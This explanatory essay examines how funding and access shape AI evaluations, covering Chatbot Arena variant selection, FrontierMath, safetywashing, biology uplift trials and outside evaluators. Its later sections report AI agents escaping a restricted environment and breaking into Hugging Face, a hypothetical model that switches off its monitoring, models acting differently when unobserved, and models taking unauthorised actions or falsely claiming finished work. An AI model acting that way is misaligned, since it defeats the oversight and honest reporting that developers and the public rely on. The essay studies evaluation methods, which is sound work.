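None of these studies compares the results of developer-funded and independent research on the same safety question, as Oostrom did for antidepressants. Researchers could start with a question that several teams have studied, such as how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They would need tests of the same version of the same model, because developers change their models often, and a record of who had received money, free use or early access. If developer-funded teams consistently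 found fewer failures, the first things to check would be how they chose prompts and defined failure. Without such a comparison, the existing evidence can show which topics developers favour and how many researchers have ties to them, but not whether developers' money affects the results.

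## AI benchmarks: who commissions the test and which results are shown

Researchers usually compare AI models with *benchmarks*, sets of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules. Developers quote the scores when they launch a model, and customers and journalists use them to judge which model is best. Even with a shared test, bias can come from who pays for the tasks and who decides which scores to publish and which benchmarks to quote.

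### Chatbot Arena and the best of several scores

Chatbot Arena began as a university project in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of AI models. Each user types in their own question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer.

The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength. The chance that one model beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths, so a model with a strength of 3 should win three-quarters of its votes against a model with a strength of 1. The published scores use a logarithmic scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the votes.

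*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under code names, then published the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified each variant's maker by asking the model who had built it.

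Publishing only the best variant's score is a form of selective publication, and it can raise a developer's score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that ten variants have the same true score, and that random error in the votes gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 93 per cent chance of scoring less than 15 points above its true score, so the chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. The highest of the ten scores therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of being at least 15 points too high, and its average excess is also about 15 points. The average excess would be about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

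Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error is about 11 points, so an error of 10 points is realistic. A model with a 15-point lead wins only about 52 per cent of votes, a difference few users would notice, but 15 points can move a model several places up a crowded ranking.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

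### What the operators disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference between the two scores for the same model was within the expected statistical noise. That is correct, since a 17-point gap would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that noise.

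LMArena had a better objection to the estimated size of the gain. Singh and colleagues had simulated variants of differing quality, and they reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the gain depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If that means 3,000 votes for each variant, LMArena's figure is plausible, because the simple calculation for equally good models gives about 14 points.

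Some of the larger gain would also be real. If the true scores of ten variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the error was still 10, the winner would score about 34 points above the family's average, and only about 7 of those points would be luck. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and customers do benefit if they can use the winning model. The ranking is still unfair to a rival that tested only one variant, because it compares one company's best attempt with another's ordinary one.

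The benefit also depends on whether the company releases the model that won. The Arena's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version to the Arena and promised to change their policies.

Singh and colleagues also disagreed with LMArena about whether the rules favoured large companies. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this plain. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard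 and had submitted some of its private variants for the study.

### Access to users' questions

Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data, Google 19.2 per cent, and all proprietary models together 61.4 per cent. LMArena objected that the researchers put the share of open models at about 9 per cent, and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent. Much of this disagreement was about definitions, because the lower figure covered only fully open-source models. Including models released in trained form but without everything used to build them raises it to 38.6 per cent.

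The questions are valuable because users repeat themselves. Of those asked in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To find out how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons with a Llama model, respectively. On a test of general knowledge, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the one with none (65.9 against 66.5 per cent).

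The paper's claim of relative gains of up to 112 per cent comes from the improvement from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that another AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment didn't measure how much the training would raise a score based on human votes. ArenaHard rankings usually match the Arena's closely, but they may stop matching once developers train for the test. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can improve results on similar questions without making a model better in general, but it doesn't show that any company gained its ranking this way.

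### The leaderboard's new rules

The operators have since adopted some of the recommendations. LMArena (2025) introduced a public list of retired models and began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the model after its release. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), published after LMArena shortened its name to Arena, addressed the problem that Llama 4 had exposed. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

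| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results to the developer privately |
| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as capacity allows |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |
| Show users the models with the most uncertain scores more often | Arena usually gives public models equal chances, with some adjustments |

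New votes reduce the advantage of picking a variant that scored well by luck. If a model's first 1,000 votes put it 15 points too high and Arena adds 3,000 new ones, the expected excess falls to about 4 points. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess. But new votes don't correct for a model that developers have tuned to please Arena's voters, and outsiders still can't see how many variants a company tried.

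Arena now sells services to companies that it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced that its revenue came from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses, and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Selling to these companies creates a conflict of interest, because Arena could lose customers by adopting rules they dislike. The conflict isn't evidence that paying improves a model's rank. Outsiders can check part of the ranking because Arena publishes its scoring code and some of its data, but Singh and colleagues found that the public data left out the private tests.

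### FrontierMath: paying for the problems and seeing the answers

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It is a benchmark of several hundred original problems in advanced mathematics, written by professional mathematicians. Only 12 are public, because a developer that had the rest could train a model on them. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

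Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions for all but a *holdout set* of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors had no equivalent access.

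Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until critics objected the following month. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so.

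These facts establish a conflict of interest, but not that OpenAI's scores were too high. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. A reader answered that Epoch should get this in writing. OpenAI has also denied using the problems to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. This denial matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. For example, it could try ten versions of a model on the problems and announce only the best result, which would raise the score for the same reason as on Chatbot Arena.

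OpenAI had announced a score of about 25 per cent for o3. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25 per cent in Epoch's own results as of September 2025. GPT-5 came closest, with 24.83 per cent, and o3 scored lower than GPT-5 and three other models. This is a reason to doubt that the announced score reflects the o3 that customers received. But the gap doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, because a company may announce one version and release another, or allow a model more computing time in its own tests.

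The holdout set was meant as a more direct test. If OpenAI's model did much better on the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI had than on the 50 whose answers it didn't, and other companies' models did not, its access to the answers would be the likely reason. The set was still unfinished when Epoch described it, after OpenAI had announced the o3 score. It is also too small to reveal a modest advantage. A model that could solve a quarter of the problems in both sets would, by chance, show a gap of more than 13 percentage points in about one comparison in 20. OpenAI also received the holdout questions, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

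Other companies' results give some reassurance about more recent scores. Epoch has added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems also commissioned by OpenAI. Epoch tested a Google system on it, entering the problems and collecting the answers itself while the developers could not watch. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. Unlike the models in most FrontierMath tests, the system had no limit on computing. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a contributor to Tier 4, reports that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90 per cent and OpenAI's newest models were slightly ahead. If companies without the answers score nearly as well as OpenAI, access can't explain most of OpenAI's current score. It could still have affected the o3 result in 2024, when a few percentage points would have made a large relative difference.

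Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish this information from the start. OpenAI kept ownership of the existing problems, but the new rules would let mathematicians refuse to help a particular company and let readers know who funded a test.

The format also limits what FrontierMath can measure. Every problem must have a single answer that a computer can check, and a model gets full marks or none. This makes scoring easy and objective, but the final answer is a surrogate endpoint for mathematical reasoning, since a model may reach it by a method that no mathematician would accept as a proof.

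### When a safety score measures general ability

A developer can also choose among existing benchmarks to show that a model is safe. Like a drug company's choice of comparator, this can produce a flattering result from accurate data. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supposed safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent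 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and zero would mean that they had no consistent relationship.

Researchers had used MT-Bench, a test of how well a model handles conversations, and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general capability, and Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1 per cent correlation. These were about as close as the relationships among ordinary capability tests, which had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The amount of computing power used to train a model predicted its alignment scores about equally well.

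Such a benchmark can mislead. Suppose a company's last four models scored 40, 50, 60 and 70 for capability and 50, 60, 70 and 80 for safety. Its next model scores 80 for capability and 91 for safety. The company can truthfully announce an 11-point gain in safety. But the earlier models suggest that a model this capable would have scored 90 without any new safety work, so only one point of the gain needs another explanation. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting general progress as safety progress.

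Ren and colleagues recommend that the creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability. This would help readers, but a benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients even if it improved only because it became more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems may cause fewer accidents, though they could also do more harm if used maliciously. A high correlation weakens a claim that safety research caused the improvement, and it makes the benchmark a poor guide to dangers that grow with capability.

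A correlation among 26 models also can't show why the two scores rise together. Companies that can afford the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training. The sample ranged from very small models to some of the best open models of early 2024. Across that range, differences in benchmark scores could mainly reflect ability, even if differences among the strongest models reflect real differences in safety.

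Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Random numbers would have almost no correlation either. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) proposes a check for a different flaw, in six benchmarks that ask whether a request is safe in the situation shown in a picture. The check measures how well a program can guess the correct label from properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, and how well AI models can guess it from the request without the picture. If either does well, a high score may have little to do with recognising danger.

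### Which safety results developers report

Developers publish many of their results in model cards, documents that describe a model and how they tested it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 of them. More than 90 per cent included the technical categories of information, while the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half. But two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, covered safety tests in detail in their documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, including tests for deception and cyberattacks.

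These counts show which subjects developers leave out, but not why. A missing result for biological risks could mean that a small developer never ran the test, or that a developer ran it and withheld a bad result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively and suggests outside audits as one remedy.

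*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that tracks how completely developers report their evaluations. The tool relies on the published record, so it can't find a test that a company ran and never mentioned. Its creators want to link it to a system for preregistering evaluations once one is in use. Until then, nobody outside a company can calculate how often the company leaves out an unfavourable safety score.

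Arena has also begun to rank models on safety. On 8 October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an Alignment Index, which uses records of real tasks to measure how often models take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a job. Developers may find the index harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions because real users set the tasks. But more capable models may make fewer false claims because they finish more jobs. The index therefore needs the same comparison with general ability that Ren and colleagues made for the older benchmarks.

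## Trials of AI help in laboratory biology: choosing participants, tasks and thresholds

Trials of *uplift* measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Researchers run them because a model that answers benchmark questions about viruses better than most virologists may still give answers that an untrained person can't use in a laboratory. The results can affect whether a developer releases a model and with what safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to the stricter protections it put on Claude Opus 4.

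### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks about creating a biological threat. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

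With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 higher for students. The average completeness score was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

That result depended on a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, for 50 comparisons. If it divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 50, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome tested.

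Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate. He wrote that it suits researchers who search many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably innocent. OpenAI wrote in its own report that missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false alarm in tests of dangerous abilities, which supports his case. But choosing the single test after seeing the data would also invite suspicion, and Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with one preregistered test.

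OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for concern. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with one of the 25 without. Marcus called the threshold arbitrary but found the fourfold difference alarming. If GPT-4 had made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would be in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time by chance.

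He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 event. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include a few stronger biologists could have done better on every one. The study was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped experts reach the threshold.

The study measured written answers, whichever statistical test is right. Walsh (2024) criticised a similar study by the research organisation RAND for using a test of planning to draw a conclusion about attacks, and thought OpenAI might have overstated its result too.

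### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of practical work, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

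The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four people with AI and five without achieved. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

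| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The result surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict it. According to Hong and colleagues, they forecast that 27 per cent of participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without would complete the core tasks.

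### How low completion rates can hide an effect

Hong and colleagues had planned for even higher success rates, 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. About 75 people in each group would have given a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. But only five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes, or 17 per cent, for a statistically significant difference.

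If AI doubled the odds of success, about 12 per cent of the AI group (nine or ten people) would finish, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect such an effect only about 36 per cent of the time. A null result would therefore be likely even if the effect were real, as with the insensitive mice in the BPA example.

Few people finish all the tasks, because the chances of success at each one multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40 to 50 per cent, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. A trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

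Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounted for differences in people's skill and the tasks' difficulty. It estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The results make a very large benefit unlikely, but are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

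For a decision about release, the top of that range matters more than whether the result is statistically significant. A developer could set a limit in advance and require a trial to show that uplift is below it, much as a non-inferiority trial limits how much worse a new drug may be than the existing one. Somebody would have to choose the limit, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note there is still no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift.

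### Five choices that can change the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested novices with mid-2025 models, but on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about three and a half. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratory trial, although the studies differed in other ways too.

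| | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 experts, 50 students | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Written tasks | Laboratory tasks | Computer-based tasks |
| Time allowed | 5 hours | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Safeguards | Off for experts, on for students | Safety filters off | On |
| Main measure | Average scores | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy |

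**Novices or experts.** In OpenAI's study, the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. Experts may ask better questions and notice wrong answers. But only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the different model. A trial of novices alone provides little evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026), which tests AI models, that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in new research is difficult to define.

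**Safeguards on or off.** A trial with a model's safeguards on measures what ordinary customers can get from it. Turning them off lets the trial measure what someone could get by evading them, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether safeguards are necessary. In OpenAI's study, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. Safeguards may matter less with other models or tasks, since 89.6 per cent of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported no difficulty getting past them.

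Giving participants more time makes a trial more realistic, but it can help either the group with AI or the group without it. In the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, so a shorter trial might have found a wider gap on that task. A longer trial might have let more people finish the hardest tasks and so made the main comparison more informative.

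Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A trial of inexperienced users may therefore underestimate what experienced users could do, while a trial with intensive coaching might overestimate what most people would achieve.

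**Full completion or partial progress.** Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This suggests some benefit, but the results for the steps are not independent of one another, for the same reason as with OpenAI's five tasks.

The result for growing cells also depended on which participants the researchers counted. The p-value was 0.059 for all participants but 0.025 for the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues treated the first figure as the main one and did not correct for testing four tasks separately. Under OpenAI's rule, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and neither result would have been significant.

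Even a single step can be hard to score. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of records from the AI group. In one step, participants chose materials, which they could do at a computer. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered wrong options along with the right ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt.

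Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) completed the task. The others might not have done as well with the right materials, since people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence that a lack of hands-on skill will keep novices from benefiting from newer models.

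Changing a threshold doesn't always bias a trial. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for producing the virus by a factor of five after the trial ended, because they had given participants too little material to meet the original one. They didn't yet know who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

### Who paid for the laboratory trial

OpenAI studied its own model, whereas Active Site is independent of the developers. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial, along with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with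 the trial's design and operations.

An advisory board had to authorise publication because the findings might be dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* calls this board independent and says its review would determine whether and when the results came out. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Nothing suggests either representative tried to delay or change the paper, and preregistration and blind assessment limited how much anyone could have affected the results. The trial was better protected against a developer's influence than OpenAI's study, but it doesn't show what researchers would have designed without the developers.

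### Incentives in both directions

A developer has a reason to welcome a null result, which makes it easier to release a model with lighter safeguards. Strict safeguards can block legitimate scientific questions and annoy customers. Semafor relayed Gizmodo's suggestion that OpenAI wanted its 2024 study to ease policymakers' concerns. Righetti reports that the laboratory trial's null result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

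Researchers and developers can also benefit from a positive result. It supports requests for money to study and prevent misuse, and a developer that publishes one looks cautious and shows that its model is powerful. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureBio, whose researchers worked on both the study by Zhang and colleagues and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, specialises in this kind of risk and has received money from the AI Safety Fund. Neither SecureBio's specialism and funding nor OpenAI's interest in a null result proves bias.

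According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic's 2024 trial of basic laboratory work found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those using Claude 4 models without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer important mistakes, and Anthropic then introduced stricter safeguards. Anthropic changed both the model and the task between trials, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from a more capable Claude. The second result is evidence against the idea that developers only want reassuring answers, though a company that advertises its caution also had something to gain from it.

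Opposing incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because the people who design a particular trial may feel only one of them. Repeating the same trial with each generation of models would make it harder to tailor the design to the incentives of the time. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, perhaps with pooled money from developers. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such work can take months to plan and run. According to METR, developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Unless they delay the release, they have to base their decision on quicker tests.

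## Outside evaluators of AI models: who sets scope, time and publication

Developers also invite third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a model or review how a company manages its risks. They collect and interpret their own evidence, so a developer can't dictate the result, but it can influence what they find by setting the terms of their access.

### From invitation to published report

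Evaluators can examine some models without the developer's invitation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the non-profit METR, lists METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. METR could evaluate the DeepSeek and Qwen models independently because their Chinese developers let anyone download them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. When developers share more, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

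The contract can limit which risks the evaluator examines. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and other abilities. It describes such work as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods. But a team that chooses its own methods can still be limited to the question the company invited it to answer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and stated that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model could easily miss this limit.

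The developer also decides which version of the model to share. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version, a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions, and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. Without the railfree version, refusals could have hidden what the model was able to do, as in the uplift trials.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, said that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio agreed to test the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. It received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

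Suppose an evaluator can run and review 200 long tasks a day, and the model tries to switch off its monitoring in one task in 1,000. In four days the evaluator completes 800 tasks and has a 45 per cent chance of never seeing the behaviour. In 20 days it completes 4,000, and that chance falls to 2 per cent. After four days the evaluator could accurately report that it found no sabotage, but this would be weak evidence that the model never attempts it, like a null result from animals that barely respond to a chemical.

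A short deadline also favours tests that the evaluator has already built and that a computer can score. An evaluator could run a set of biology questions in an afternoon, but would have to follow people for months to learn whether they become dependent on a chatbot.

Finally, the developer may review the draft. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Even a small cut can matter. If an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses one attack in five, and the company removes that figure as confidential, the report might still accurately say that the monitoring has weaknesses, but readers wouldn't know how serious they were.

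The investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates several of these steps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

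OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. However, they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement when drafting and editing. Their admission is good evidence that dependence on future access can influence a report, even if every conclusion in this one was correct.

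### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with *black-box* access can send a model requests and read its answers, much as a customer does. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also examine or alter the calculations that produce those answers. Neither kind of access includes information about how the developer uses the model within the company.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A question this helps to answer |
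|---|---|---|
| Normal interface | Send requests and read answers | How often does the model help to write a fraudulent email? |
| Version without safeguards | Test abilities that refusals would hide | How much could the model help someone who evades its safeguards? |
| Written reasoning | Read the steps that lead to an answer | Does the model's reasoning mention that this is a test? |
| Model internals | Examine and alter the model's calculations | Does the model have tendencies that its answers don't reveal? |
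| Company systems, records and staff | Inspect logs, attack the monitoring, interview employees | Would the company notice if its own agents misbehaved? |

With black-box access, the evaluator tests much the same thing that customers use, and other researchers can often repeat the work. But a model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may be reliably safe, or it may behave differently when nothing suggests it is being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. A model's written reasoning and internals can help evaluators tell these two cases apart, though neither is fully reliable.

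An evaluator with access only to the model could not have determined whether OpenAI's restrictions could contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators have tested models through a remote connection, without seeing the systems in which developers build and use them. They argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators have access to staff, documents and internal systems comparable to what employees doing similar work have. Regulators already inspect banks, nuclear plants and meat producers on site.

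Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that indicate how much an audit can establish. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice in AI. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

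When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it saw more than the public did but still relied on the company for information. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, METR read five passages missing from the report's public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but a reviewer who relies on documents and answers may not know what else to ask for.

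### What evaluators tend to miss

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover social effects, such as addiction to AI, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms. For example, the same model may need one test for ranking job applicants and another for drafting emails. Some of these researchers work for organisations that could carry out such evaluations, so they might benefit from a broader market, but their point about job applicants is still good.

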